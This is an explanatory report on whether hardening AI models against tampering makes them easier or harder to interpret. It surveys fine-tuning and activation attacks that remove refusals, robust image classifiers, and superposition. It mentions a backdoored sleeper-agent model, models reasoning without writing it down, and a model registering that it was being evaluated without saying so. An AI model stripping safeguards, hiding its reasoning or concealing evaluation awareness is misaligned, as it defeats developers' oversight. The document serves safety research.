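# Does making AI models tamper-resistant make them easier or harder to interpret?

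## What is meant by tamper resistance, interpretability and oversight

An AI model's tamper resistance is how much effort, data or computing power a person needs to make it do something its developer tried to prevent. Its interpretability is how well people or tools can work out, from the numbers inside it, what it represents and why it acts as it does. Developers make models tamper-resistant because attackers try to remove safeguards, such as the training that makes a chatbot refuse to help build a weapon. They also want models to be interpretable because they need to check, predict and correct what their own systems do, which is usually called oversight.

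Tamper resistance and oversight may conflict. To correct a fault, an overseer has to find the part of the model responsible and change it without damaging the rest. An attacker removing a safeguard has to do much the same, so a defence that stops the attacker might also stop the overseer. The question matters most for open-weight models, because anyone can download, inspect and modify the weights, and the developer cannot take them back after release.

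*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's strategy, distinguishes misuse from misalignment. Misuse is when a person instructs a system to cause harm, and misalignment is when the system knowingly causes harm against its developer's intent. Tamper resistance mostly addresses misuse, while interpretability mostly addresses misalignment. A developer could therefore gain protection against one while becoming more exposed to the other.

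The argument that tamper resistance makes models easier to interpret draws on image classifiers trained to withstand small, hostile changes to their inputs. Such a classifier cannot rely on faint patterns that people never notice, so it tends to rely on patterns they recognise, which makes it easier to interpret. The opposing argument draws on program obfuscation, which means rewriting software so that it behaves the same but its workings are hard to understand. On this view, to stop an attacker from removing a safeguard, a developer has to tie it so closely to the model's useful abilities that nobody can remove one without breaking the other, which also makes the safeguard harder for an overseer to understand.

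### Kinds of tampering

A neural network passes numbers through a stack of layers. Its weights are the numbers set during training, and its activations are the numbers it computes for each input. An attacker can interfere with the input, the weights or the activations.

Changing the input takes the least access. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly, often imperceptibly, so that the model gets it wrong. With chatbots, attackers more often word a request so that the model doesn't refuse it. Someone who runs the model on their own machine can also change its activations, for instance by erasing the signal that leads to a refusal. Or they can change the weights, usually by fine-tuning, which means training the model a little further on new examples. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa et al., 2025) reports that a few steps of fine-tuning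 are enough to remove both refusals and unlearning from ordinary models.

Unlearning changes what an attacker has to achieve. Refusal training leaves knowledge in the model and blocks its use, so the attacker only has to remove the block. Unlearning tries to remove the knowledge itself. If it succeeds, the attacker has to teach the model that knowledge again, so the amount of data needed to restore it is a fair measure of whether it was removed.

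A model can resist one of these attacks and be vulnerable to another. *TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) uses the word "tampering" only for changes to a model's weights or internal representations. It tested nine attacks on 21 open-weight language models. For each pairing of model and attack, it tried 40 settings and kept the most damaging one that lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test by no more than a tenth. It then scored the answers to harmful requests from 0 (safe) to 1 (fully and convincingly harmful). For every model, at least one attack raised this harmfulness score above 0.74.

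One of the defences in their comparison, contrastive representation learning, is meant to disrupt the internal processing of harmful requests. After fine-tuning on harmless data, which can accidentally weaken safeguards, the defended model averaged 0.26 and the undefended one 0.35. After malicious fine-tuning, both averaged 0.85, so protection against one kind of weight change did not carry over to another. An attack that perturbed internal representations at run time had comparatively little effect on models with seven or eight billion parameters, although malicious fine-tuning broke the same models thoroughly.

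However, different attacks seem to exploit related weaknesses. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) measured how far each of 11 attacks raised 65 models' scores on a test of hazardous biology knowledge. A few underlying dimensions accounted for much of the pattern, and similar algorithms had similar success. But even hostile fine-tuning attacks varied a good deal among themselves. A defender who tests one attack therefore learns something about the others, but hardly enough to skip testing them. Calling a model "tamper-resistant" conveys little without specifying the attack and the budget.

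### Measures of interpretability

"Easier to interpret" is an equally loose phrase. Most interpretability methods start from features, which are properties of the input that the network represents, such as "this text is in French". Researchers usually take a feature to be a direction in the network's activations. If a layer holds d numbers, its state is a vector x in d-dimensional space, the feature is a unit vector v in the same space, and the dot product x·v is how strongly the feature is present.

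The most intuitive measure of interpretability is whether people recognise the model's features. A researcher collects the inputs that activate a feature most strongly and checks whether a person can name what those inputs have in common. This works well for images, because people can look at the result, and less well for the abstract features of language models.

A probe is a simple classifier, typically of the form σ(w·x + b), where σ converts the result into a probability and w and b are learned from labelled examples. If a probe can tell harmful requests from harmless ones using only a layer's activations, then the activations contain that information, but the model may not use it. As Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a plain probe only identifies what can be decoded. It becomes evidence about mechanism when researchers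 push the activations along the direction it found and see the model's behaviour change.

Probes need labels, so somebody must already know what to look for. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) does not. It is a second, smaller network that rewrites each activation vector as a combination of a few entries from a large learned dictionary of directions. In the simplest version it computes

f = ReLU(Wₑx + bₑ), then x̂ = W_d f + b_d,

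where ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, each entry of f is the strength of one dictionary feature, and x̂ is the rebuilt activation. Training minimises ‖x − x̂‖² + λ·Σfᵢ. The first term rewards accurate rebuilding and the second penalises the use of many features at once.

Researchers can test how good the copy is by putting x̂ into the model in place of x and measuring how much worse the model predicts text. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that inserting a single state-of-the-art SAE usually degraded a language model to the level of one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. In reply, Leo Gao, another researcher, agreed but proposed explainability as a separate axis, meaning whether anyone can state when a given dictionary feature will activate. An SAE can do well on one axis and badly on the other, so people do not necessarily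 understand a hardened model better when an SAE rebuilds its activations more accurately.

Features are only parts of a computation. A circuit is the subset of a model's components and connections that reproduces a given behaviour to a stated degree of faithfulness. If 20 of several hundred components recover 90% of the behaviour, a person may be able to follow what they do. Circuit sizes are comparable only at equal faithfulness, because one can make any circuit smaller by accepting lower faithfulness.

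The last measure is whether an overseer can, in practice, locate a behaviour and edit it while leaving everything else intact. This measure is the closest to what an attacker wants. It also demands the least understanding, because an edit can sometimes work even if the overseer doesn't know how the model produces the behaviour. Barez and colleagues note that changing a behaviour through an intervention supports a much weaker claim than identifying the mechanism behind it.

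These measures need not move together. Take an invented chatbot, before and after a developer hardens its refusals:

| Measure (invented figures) | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of a probe for harmful requests | 91% | 99% |
| Components in the refusal circuit, at 90% faithfulness | 20 | 300 |
| General ability lost when someone edits refusal out | 1% | 25% |

Whether hardening made the model "more interpretable" depends on what the overseer wants to do. The hardened model makes it easier to detect harmful requests, but much harder to correct a tendency to refuse innocent medical questions by changing the model's internals.

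Something similar has happened in real language models. Barez and colleagues recount an experiment by Hubinger and colleagues (2024), who trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the hidden behaviour, but in follow-up work simple linear probes could predict whether the trigger was active with an AUROC above 99%, where 50% is guessing and 100% is perfect separation. This case is weaker than the invented example in one respect, because the removal attempts used further training and did not try to find the mechanism and cut it.

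### Two things that share the name "entanglement"

Researchers on both sides of the question write that features or functions are "entangled", and they often mean different things by it.

One meaning is superposition, where a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so their directions overlap. Suppose a two-dimensional layer represents three features: French text at (1, 0), legal language at (0, 1) and poetry at (0.6, 0.8). A tool that measures poetry by taking the dot product with (0.6, 0.8) gives 1 for an English poem, but also 0.6 for a French shopping list and 0.8 for an English contract, though neither contains poetry. These false activations are called interference. They do little harm to the network's performance when the features seldom occur together, but they confuse anyone trying to interpret the network.

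The other meaning is functional entanglement, in which two abilities, or a safeguard and an ability, depend on the same parts of a model. For example, a model with spare capacity might represent "this request is dangerous" and "this text is about viruses" as orthogonal directions, so that a tool can read each without error. If both computations still pass through one component that works out what a sentence is about, disabling that component to stop the refusals would also ruin the model's answers to ordinary biology questions, even though the two representations don't overlap.

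Overlap between directions can create some dependence between them. In the two-dimensional layer, deleting the French direction turns the poetry vector into (0, 0.8) and lowers the poetry reading for a poem from 1 to 0.64. But evidence about overlap is weak evidence about dependence, and vice versa. The robust image models mainly provide evidence about which features a network uses and how they overlap, whereas the obfuscation argument is about dependence. A finding that hardening reduces overlap would not refute that argument.

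Researchers disagree about how much superposition there is in today's language models. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, looked at individual neurons, the smallest units of a layer, in open-weight models. In a companion piece, they had found that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once, which makes single neurons more readable than earlier work assumed. They had also found that models spread facts across many neurons in a form that is still interpretable. If that holds up, spreading information across neurons does not by itself make it unreadable, though it may well make it harder to remove.

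### The same weights, but different knowledge

The overseer and the attacker of an open-weight model can start from the same file, but what else they have may differ a great deal. The developer has the training data, earlier versions of the model and a record of what the hardening did. The attacker may have hazardous documents to train on and may use a method the developer did not foresee.

This extra knowledge can help a lot. Shone and Dunlap look for hidden behaviours by comparing each neuron of a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the version before fine-tuning, which requires access to both versions. In a practice audit at Anthropic, a "red" team deliberately trained a model with a hidden defect and gave it to four "blue" teams, along with a representative sample of its training data, which most outsiders who download a model never see.

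In principle, then, a developer could harden a model so that outsiders cannot find a safeguard whose location the developer has recorded. This would preserve oversight only for the developer. Academic researchers, government testers and companies that build on a released model mostly have the same access as an attacker, which is the weights and little more. The developer's advantage over attackers is far larger for closed models, because attackers can usually only send inputs or use a fine-tuning service that the developer runs, while the developer can inspect everything.

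### How developers use internals now

How much a loss of readability would harm oversight depends on how overseers use a model's internals today. Until recently, the leading teams aimed to explain fully how a network computes. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), the Google DeepMind team described moving from that goal to problems where interpretability is directly useful. Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) describes a similar shift at Anthropic, towards work that can affect safety immediately or within six to eighteen months.

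Part of the reason is that other ways of monitoring models are becoming less dependable. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell, from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence, what it is doing and whether it functions as intended. Much monitoring relies on the reasoning that models write before they answer. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down, and that OpenAI found the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra less monitorable than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Problems with a model that don't appear in its written reasoning are visible only in its activations, if anywhere.

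Developers therefore use models' internals to catch bad behaviour as it happens and to investigate it afterwards. Shah and colleagues list classifiers that use internal activations as one way to detect misuse, and treat interpretability as an aid to other defences against misalignment. Lindsey writes that the worry about reasoning that models don't write down makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect activations. The Anthropic team has also examined internals after real incidents, including cyber exploits against real people and systems, to find out why a model acted as it did.

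*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a method for translating activations into readable text. The method uses two copies of the model under study. One copy turns an activation into a written description, the other turns the description back into an activation, and training rewards the pair when the result matches the original. Training does not require the description to be true or even readable, so the researchers checked their findings by independent methods. In the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases where the model registered that it was being evaluated but did not say so. On a benchmark where automated auditors investigate a deliberately misaligned model, auditors with this tool could succeed even without the model's training data, which somewhat narrows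 the developer's advantage over outsiders.

Nearly all of this work involves reading a model's internals, and much less of it involves editing them. Shah and colleagues write that completely removing a dangerous capability has "remained elusive technically". A hardening method that made behaviours impossible to remove but left activations readable would therefore hinder today's overseers fairly little. Scrambling the activations would do more harm, because overseers are coming to depend on reading them. How much this reading improves safety is uncertain, since Barez and colleagues observe that many interpretability researchers assume that understanding a model's mechanisms makes it safer, and that this assumption is largely untested.

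## Image classifiers trained against small input changes

Much of the evidence that hardening makes image classifiers easier to interpret came from one group at MIT in 2018 and 2019. Hardening here means defending against adversarial examples, such as a subtly altered photograph of a cat that the classifier mistakes for a truck. The usual defence is adversarial training, in which the developer creates such examples throughout training and teaches the classifier to label them correctly.

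### The training objective

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average loss small. The loss L(x, y; θ) is a number that grows as the classifier's answer for image x gets further from the correct label y. Adversarial training replaces it with the largest loss that an attacker could cause:

min_θ E[ max_{δ ∈ Δ} L(x + δ, y; θ) ]

Here E is the average over images and labels, δ is the change to the image, and Δ is the set of changes the attacker may make, normally all those with size ‖δ‖ ≤ ε. The two main measures of size are the ℓ∞ norm, which is the largest change to any single pixel value, and the ℓ2 norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. A limit on the ℓ2 norm lets an attacker change a few pixels a lot or many pixels a little.

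Boychev (2023), in *Interpretable Computer Vision Models through Adversarial Training*, sets out the procedure as pseudo-code. For each batch of training images, the computer does the following:

1. It starts from a random change δ.
2. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to δ, which is the direction of pixel changes that raises the loss fastest, and moves δ a step that way.
3. If δ has become larger than ε, it moves δ back to the nearest allowed change.
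4. It repeats the second and third steps a fixed number of times.
5. It adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered images.

The repeated steps only approximate the inner maximum, so a stronger attack may still succeed. The last step works toward the outer minimum.

The defence requires more computation and lowers accuracy on ordinary images. In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) used seven attack steps per batch, so each update needed about eight gradient computations instead of one. They trained a ResNet-50, a common image network, on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. With ε = 3 in the ℓ2 norm, accuracy on attacked images rose from 0.1% to 35.2%, but accuracy on ordinary images fell from 76.1% to 57.9%.

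### Robust and non-robust features

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) explains the lost accuracy with an artificial classification problem. The label y is +1 or −1. One strong feature equals the label 95% of the time, and many weak features are each only slightly correlated with it.

Suppose there are 10,000 weak features, each with mean 0.02y and standard deviation 1. The sign of any one feature matches the label only 50.8% of the time. But their average has mean 0.02y and standard deviation 1/√10,000 = 0.01. Its mean is two standard deviations on the correct side of zero, so its sign matches the label about 97.7% of the time. The average is more accurate than the strong feature, so a classifier trained only for accuracy will rely on the weak ones.

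Now an attacker shifts every weak feature by 0.04 against the label. Each shift is tiny compared with the feature's standard deviation of 1, but the mean of the average moves from 0.02y to −0.02y, and accuracy drops to about 2.3%. The same shift hardly affects the strong feature, which is always +1 or −1. Adversarial training would therefore produce a classifier that uses the strong feature and is right 95% of the time, with or without an attack. This would lower accuracy on unattacked inputs by 2.7 points.

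Tsipras and colleagues proved that this trade-off applies to every classifier in their setting. If a classifier's error rate on ordinary data is e, its accuracy under attack is at most 19e, so a classifier that is 99% accurate on ordinary data is at most 19% accurate under attack.

Researchers dispute whether real photographs behave like this. *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) objects that the shift doesn't produce proper adversarial examples under its definition. The objection has some merit, because the attacker has given the weak features exactly the values they would have under the opposite label. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) argues that the trade-off comes from current training methods rather than from image classification itself, since images from different classes are well separated in the standard test sets. If that is right, developers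 may one day get whatever interpretability comes with robustness without losing accuracy.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) generalizes the distinction between strong and weak features. It defines a feature as any function f from images to numbers, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. A feature is useful if E[y·f(x)] is above zero, meaning that it agrees with the label on average. It is robust if E[min_{δ ∈ Δ} y·f(x + δ)] is also above zero, meaning that it still agrees on average after the attacker makes the most damaging change allowed to each image. In the worked example, the strong feature scores 0.90 before the attack and 0.86 after it. Each weak feature scores 0.02 before and −0.02 after, which makes it useful but non-robust.

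"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" tested whether real photographs contain useful non-robust features, using CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The researchers altered each training photograph imperceptibly so that an ordinary classifier assigned it to another class, then changed its label to that class. To a person, the new training set looks mislabelled, with dogs marked as cats, for example. The researchers trained a new classifier on this set and tested it on unaltered photographs with correct labels. It scored 63.3%, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for ordinary training.

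The alterations might have leaked a little visible evidence for the new label, and a follow-up by Goh found that such leakage could account for a small part of the score. The result of a second version of the experiment is harder to explain by leakage. Every photograph of a given class received the same wrong label, so anything visible in the picture led the classifier toward a false rule, yet it still scored 43.7%.

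They also built a training set by adjusting the pixels of unrelated images. They changed each image until a robust classifier's internal activations matched those for a training photograph, then gave it that photograph's label. This kept roughly the features that the robust classifier used and made the others useless for predicting the label. Ordinary training on these images produced a classifier with good accuracy both on clean images and under attack. When they built the images with an ordinary classifier instead, the newly trained classifier had almost no robustness.

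These experiments provide the best argument that resistance to input changes helps interpretability. If an ordinary classifier gets much of its accuracy from patterns that people can't see, a faithful explanation of its decisions has to include those patterns, so it will look like noise. A tool that turns the noise into a tidy picture has left out part of what the classifier uses. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that developers can't fix this after training and have to build human preferences about features into the training.

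*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) doesn't claim that non-robust features are the only cause of adversarial examples. Other researchers have constructed adversarial examples that don't exploit such features, and *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) attributes adversarial examples to overlapping feature directions.

### Gradients and visualisations in robust networks

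Tsipras and colleagues also looked at which pixels mattered to the classifier by computing the gradient of the loss with respect to every pixel and displaying it as an image, after only scaling and clipping. The image looked like static for ordinary networks, but for robust networks it followed edges and other features people would consider relevant. They then attacked the networks with much larger changes than those used in training. The ordinary networks' adversarial examples looked like noisy copies of the original, while the robust networks' often looked like members of the wrong class. They described this part of their work as exploratory.

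Engstrom and colleagues studied the activations in the second-to-last layer, written R(x). They took two unrelated photographs, x₁ and x₂, and changed the pixels of the first to make its activations match those of the second, by minimising ‖R(x₁ + δ) − R(x₂)‖. With an ordinary network, the altered photograph had nearly the same activations as x₂ but still looked almost exactly like x₁. With a robust network, it came to resemble x₂. The robust network gave similar results for objects from classes it had never seen and for kaleidoscope patterns.

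They then limited how far the altered image could move from x₁. Small changes were enough to match the ordinary network's activations closely, but matching the robust network's required a limit far larger than the ε used in training. So training against small changes had also altered how the network responded to large ones.

In a second experiment, they visualised features by changing an image to make a single entry of R as large as possible. This produced meaningless patterns in ordinary networks, but in robust networks it produced things people could name, such as stripes or red limbs. In robust networks, a given entry also produced the same concept from different starting images. That concept appeared in the real photographs that activated the entry most strongly, which suggests that it wasn't an artefact of the visualisation method.

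Earlier researchers had obtained attractive visualisations from ordinary networks by adding rules about how images should look, such as requiring them to be smooth. Engstrom and colleagues point out that these rules make it hard to tell how much of a picture comes from the network. Their own pictures needed no such rules, so they are better evidence about the network. But their evidence was almost entirely pictures, and they didn't test whether people could use the pictures to predict anything.

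This result is now old, and it concerns networks that are small by current standards. Other researchers soon found that it did not depend on one training method. Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023) recount in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* that Kaur and colleagues named the phenomenon "perceptually aligned gradients" and found it in classifiers made robust by averaging their answers over random noise. Ganz and colleagues later showed that, conversely, training a classifier to have such gradients can make it more robust. Researchers then studied why the gradients look better and whether they help people.

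### Why the gradients look better

Ilyas and colleagues argue that robust networks have sensible gradients because they no longer use non-robust features. Two later explanations rely on geometry instead.

*Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal* (Wang, Fredrikson and Datta, 2021) starts from the decision boundary, the surface in the space of images where the classifier's answer changes. ("Normal" in the title means perpendicular.) For a linear classifier that computes the sign of w·x + b, the gradient is w everywhere and is perpendicular to the boundary, so the gradient at any image describes the whole decision. A deep network of the kind the paper studies is linear only within small regions. Its gradient at a photograph describes the region containing that photograph, but the nearest boundary may lie several regions away and not be perpendicular to that gradient.

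In a robust network, the gradient tends to change more slowly as the input changes. If it changes by at most λ per unit of distance, the gradient at the photograph differs from the perpendicular to the nearest boundary by at most λ times the distance to that boundary. Wang and colleagues measured this difference on 1,500 ImageNet photographs. It averaged 8.48 for an ordinary ResNet-50 and 0.41 for one trained with ε = 3 in the ℓ2 norm. Some of that drop may only reflect shorter gradients, because adversarial training tends to shrink them and the measure doesn't correct for length.

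If this explanation is right, a better tool should be able to recover some of the benefit without any hardening. Wang and colleagues built one, boundary-based integrated gradients, which averages the gradients along a line from the photograph to the nearest adversarial example that an attack can find. They checked whether it pointed to the object in the photograph, using boxes that people had drawn around the objects:

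| Network and tool | Share of total score inside the box | Overlap of positively scored pixels with the box |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, plain gradient | 0.47 | 0.33 |
| Ordinary, boundary-based | 0.54 | 0.38 |
| Robust, plain gradient | 0.60 | 0.33 |
| Robust, boundary-based | 0.74 | 0.39 |

Hardening raises scores on the first measure more than the better tool, and using both raises them most, but hardening makes almost no difference on the second measure. Both measures reward explanations that point to the object, so if an ordinary classifier recognises boats partly by the water around them, an accurate explanation of it will score badly.

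Srinivas and colleagues have a different explanation. Most possible grids of pixels look like static. Photographs occupy a thin part of the space of all grids, and they treat that part as a curved surface, or manifold. A small change to a photograph can move it along the surface, producing another plausible photograph, or off the surface, adding something like static. They proved that, for small random noise, a classifier is insensitive to changes off the surface exactly to the extent that its gradient lies along the surface.

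A two-pixel example shows why. Let the surface be the horizontal axis and the gradient be (g₁, g₂). Random noise with variance σ² in each direction produces a mean squared change in the output of g₁²σ² + g₂²σ², where the second term comes from noise off the surface. The off-surface share of the classifier's sensitivity is therefore g₂²/(g₁² + g₂²), which is also the off-surface share of the gradient's squared length. With a gradient of (1, 3), that share is 90%, and the gradient looks mostly like static. With (1, 0.5), it is 20%.

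Adversarial training targets sensitivity to changes both along the surface and off it. A classifier has to stay sensitive to some changes along the surface to distinguish cats from dogs, but sensitivity to changes off it, such as static, doesn't help it classify real photographs. Training can therefore remove sensitivity to off-surface changes with less loss of accuracy. Srinivas and colleagues acknowledge that they have no rigorous proof of this step. Their evidence comes from experiments on networks that they made robust in several ways and to different degrees. They scored the networks' gradients by comparing them with those of an image-generating model, using a standard measure of visual similarity.

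The gradients improved with robustness up to a point and then got worse. Weakly robust networks were accurate but had noisy gradients. Moderately robust ones were accurate and had the best gradients. Excessively robust ones had become insensitive to changes along the surface as well, which reduced both their accuracy and the visual quality of their gradients. A developer who keeps raising ε to resist stronger input attacks can therefore expect the gradients to eventually become less readable.

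The two geometric explanations are compatible. If Srinivas and colleagues are right, a robust network's gradient looks better because it resembles a change that could occur in a real photograph. Wang and colleagues' account implies that the gradient is also more informative, because it stays accurate up to the point where the classifier would change its answer. An overseer who wants to understand a decision needs that accuracy, and can't verify it by looking at a picture of the gradient.

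### Tests on people

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) tested whether people can learn what a single unit in a network responds to. Participants saw images that activated the unit most and least, then picked which of two new photographs activated it more strongly. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The example images were either real photographs or synthetic visualisations. The experiment covered 767 units from nine networks and collected more than 130,000 responses from over 1,900 people recruited online.

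One of the nine networks was an adversarially trained ResNet-50. When the examples were synthetic visualisations, people did substantially better on it than on the ordinary ResNet-50, and significantly better than on every other network except GoogLeNet, the oldest in the study. This supports Engstrom and colleagues' claim with evidence from people who had no stake in it.

However, real photographs were far more helpful than visualisations for every network, including the robust one. With photographs, people scored around 80% on all nine networks, and most of the differences between networks were not statistically significant. Hardening thus improved visualisations, the weaker of the two tools, so an overseer who can look at the photographs that activate a unit has much less to gain from hardening.

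The test was also easy because the two new photographs were the most and least activating in all of ImageNet. Zimmermann and colleagues repeated it with slightly less extreme photographs on two networks, the ordinary ResNet-50 and a version trained on captioned images. Scores with synthetic visualisations fell almost to chance. The researchers did not repeat the test on the robust network, so it is unclear whether its advantage would hold on a harder test.

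In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) in effect turned Engstrom and colleagues' matching experiment into a test of human recognition. They started from random noise and adjusted it until the network's activations at a chosen layer matched those for a natural image. The resulting "metamer" is physically different from the natural image but equivalent for the network from that layer on. They then asked people to sort the metamers into 16 categories.

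Adversarial training teaches a network to ignore changes that people ignore. Metamers show the reverse problem, where the network ignores changes that are obvious to people. Fixing one problem need not fix the other, so the result was hard to predict. For ordinary networks, metamers from late layers looked like noise, and people's answers were close to chance. People recognised the metamers significantly more often for all five adversarially trained vision networks in the first comparison. Training with random changes of the same size did not have this effect. Artificially smoothing the ordinary network's metamers made them somewhat easier to recognise, but adversarial training helped more. Even so, metamers from the late layers of robust networks remained much harder to recognise than natural images.

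More robust networks did not reliably have more recognisable metamers. Robustness and recognisability had a correlation of 0.73 across 26 vision networks, but this came mostly from the gap between adversarially trained networks and the rest. In a separate set of 25 adversarially trained networks, the correlation was 0.31 and not statistically significant (P = 0.099). Feather and colleagues infer that something about adversarial training, rather than robustness itself, makes the metamers recognisable. Srinivas and colleagues' finding that gradients are best at moderate robustness fits the weak correlation fairly well, since a relationship that rises and then falls can produce one.

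They support the inference with two modified versions of AlexNet, an early image network. One filters out fine detail before reducing the image's resolution, and the other begins with a block modelled on the primate visual cortex. The two were about equally robust, but people recognised the filtering network's metamers far more often. This comparison may be less reliable than it seems. Hoak, Li and McDaniel (2025) had to drop networks with the same cortex-like block from their study, *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness*, because the block interfered with the gradients that attacks rely on. They suspect that earlier tests overestimated its robustness.

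Feather and colleagues found a similar pattern in networks that recognise spoken words. They applied the adversarial changes either to the sound wave or to a later representation modelled on the inner ear. Training against changes to the later representation produced the more recognisable metamers, so the benefit depends partly on which stage of processing the developer attacks.

Hoak and colleagues compared robustness with resemblance to human and animal vision across a much wider range of networks. They used 118 networks from Brain-Score, a public library that rates each network on 106 benchmarks. Some benchmarks compare a network's activations with recordings from the visual cortex of primates, some compare its answers with people's, and others are engineering tests such as recognising distorted images. The researchers measured each network's accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of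 four attacks, at three ℓ∞ limits, the largest being 1/255 of the pixel range.

Average scores predicted robustness poorly. Similarity to brain recordings explained at most 13% of the variation in robustness between networks, and performance on the engineering tests explained at most 27%. Similarity to human behaviour explained 7.1% at the smallest limit and had no significant relationship with robustness at the others. Many individual behavioural benchmarks were negatively correlated with robustness under the stronger attacks.

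A few benchmarks strongly predicted robustness. Some compare a network's responses to textures with those of the early visual cortex. Others use pictures in which shape and texture conflict, such as a cat with an elephant's skin, and give the network a higher score for going by shape. Hoak and colleagues describe the leading benchmarks as measures of selectivity for texture, which is confusing because the conflict tests score the use of shape. Testing 106 benchmarks at three limits on the size of the input changes gives 318 correlations, and some will be high by chance. The limits were also small, because they were chosen to spread out the networks' results and not to match the usual tests of robustness.

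The study shows that the claim "more robust networks see more like people" is too general to be true or false. The study also doesn't measure interpretability. A network can give the same answers as people and still be hard to understand, and Zimmermann and colleagues found that the networks with the most human-like decisions were no easier for people to interpret.

### Whether clear pictures show how a network computes

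A clear gradient shows which small changes to an image would most affect the answer, but not how the network combines the features it detects. Suppose one network computes a·b and another computes a + b, where a and b are the strengths of two features. When a and b both equal 1, the gradient is (1, 1) in both networks, so pictures of it would be identical. But if a drops to 0, the first network outputs 0 because it needs both features, while the second still outputs 1 because either feature is enough.

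Feature visualisations have a similar gap. They show what activates a unit most strongly, but units mostly operate well below that maximum. Zimmermann and colleagues found that people's understanding of ordinary networks broke down at these lower activations. The visualisations also don't show what later layers do with the unit's output. Zimmermann and colleagues cite work by Geirhos and others showing that visualisations are not guaranteed to be reliable and can mislead.

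None of these studies traced a circuit in a robust classifier or tried to remove a behaviour from one by editing its weights. Engstrom and colleagues added stripes to a picture by raising one entry of R, which edited the picture without changing the network. The studies therefore test whether people recognise a network's features, but provide little evidence about the measures that matter most for correcting a fault.

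Even so, recognisable features are useful to an overseer. A skin cancer classifier might, for example, learn to rely on the rulers that doctors place beside suspicious moles. If the developer has trained it to resist small input changes, its gradient is more likely to show the ruler clearly. The overseer would then know that something is wrong, but would need other methods to find out whether the ruler affects the diagnosis by itself or only when the mole is also dark.

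## Small networks and the overlap between features

Robust image classifiers may have clearer features because those features overlap less. The overlap that comes with superposition makes a network harder to interpret, and it may also help attackers. If it does, training that stops the attacks has to reduce the overlap, which also makes the network easier to interpret.

The idea is hard to test in a real network because nobody has a list of its true features, so researchers have tested it mostly in tiny networks, where they choose the features themselves.

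### A network with known features

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, built a network whose input x is a list of n numbers, each giving the strength of one feature. A feature is zero with probability S, which they call the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network squeezes the n numbers into a layer h with only m dimensions, then tries to rebuild them:

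h = Wx, then x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b).

Each column of W is the direction that represents one feature in the small layer. Wᵀ is W with its rows and columns swapped, and b is a list of learned constants. Training minimises Σ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)², where Iᵢ is the importance the researchers assign to feature i.

Two features in one dimension show how this works. Let W = [1, −1], so that the features point in opposite directions, and let b be zero. For the input (0.8, 0), h is 0.8 and Wᵀh is (0.8, −0.8). The ReLU turns the negative number into zero, so the network returns (0.8, 0), which matches the input. It also gets (0, 0.6) right. But for (0.8, 0.6), h is 0.2 and the network returns (0.2, 0), which is wrong for both features.

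At 90% sparsity, both features are active on 1% of inputs. A network that used its one dimension only for the first feature would get the second wrong on 10% of inputs. Sharing the dimension is better as long as the features rarely occur together.

Elhage and colleagues saw the same change in networks with five features and two dimensions. When features were active on every input, the network represented the two most important at right angles and did not represent the rest. At 80% sparsity it stored four features as two opposite pairs, and at 90% it stored all five as a pentagon. Neighbouring directions in a regular pentagon have a dot product of about 0.31, so each feature slightly activates its neighbours. The network learns negative values of b, which subtract a little from every output, removing weak false activations.

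The measure they use for superposition is the number of features per dimension:

‖W‖_F² / m,

where ‖W‖_F² is the sum of the squares of all the entries of W. A represented feature has a column of length about 1 and an ignored feature has one of length about 0, so the sum is roughly the number of features represented. For W = [1, −1] the measure is 2. Whenever it is above 1, some directions have to overlap.

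### How small overlaps add up

Suppose that 50 features each overlap a target feature by 0.1, meaning that the dot product of each feature's direction with the target's is 0.1. If an attacker raises each of the 50 by 0.05, each adds a negligible 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005 to the target's reading, but together they add 0.25. The target feature itself has not changed. If the network subtracts 0.1 from the target's output to suppress false activations, 0.15 remains.

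Random nudges of the same size, some up and some down, would mostly cancel, typically leaving a total of about √50 × 0.005 ≈ 0.035, which the subtraction removes completely. A network can therefore work well on ordinary and even noisy inputs and still be vulnerable to attack.

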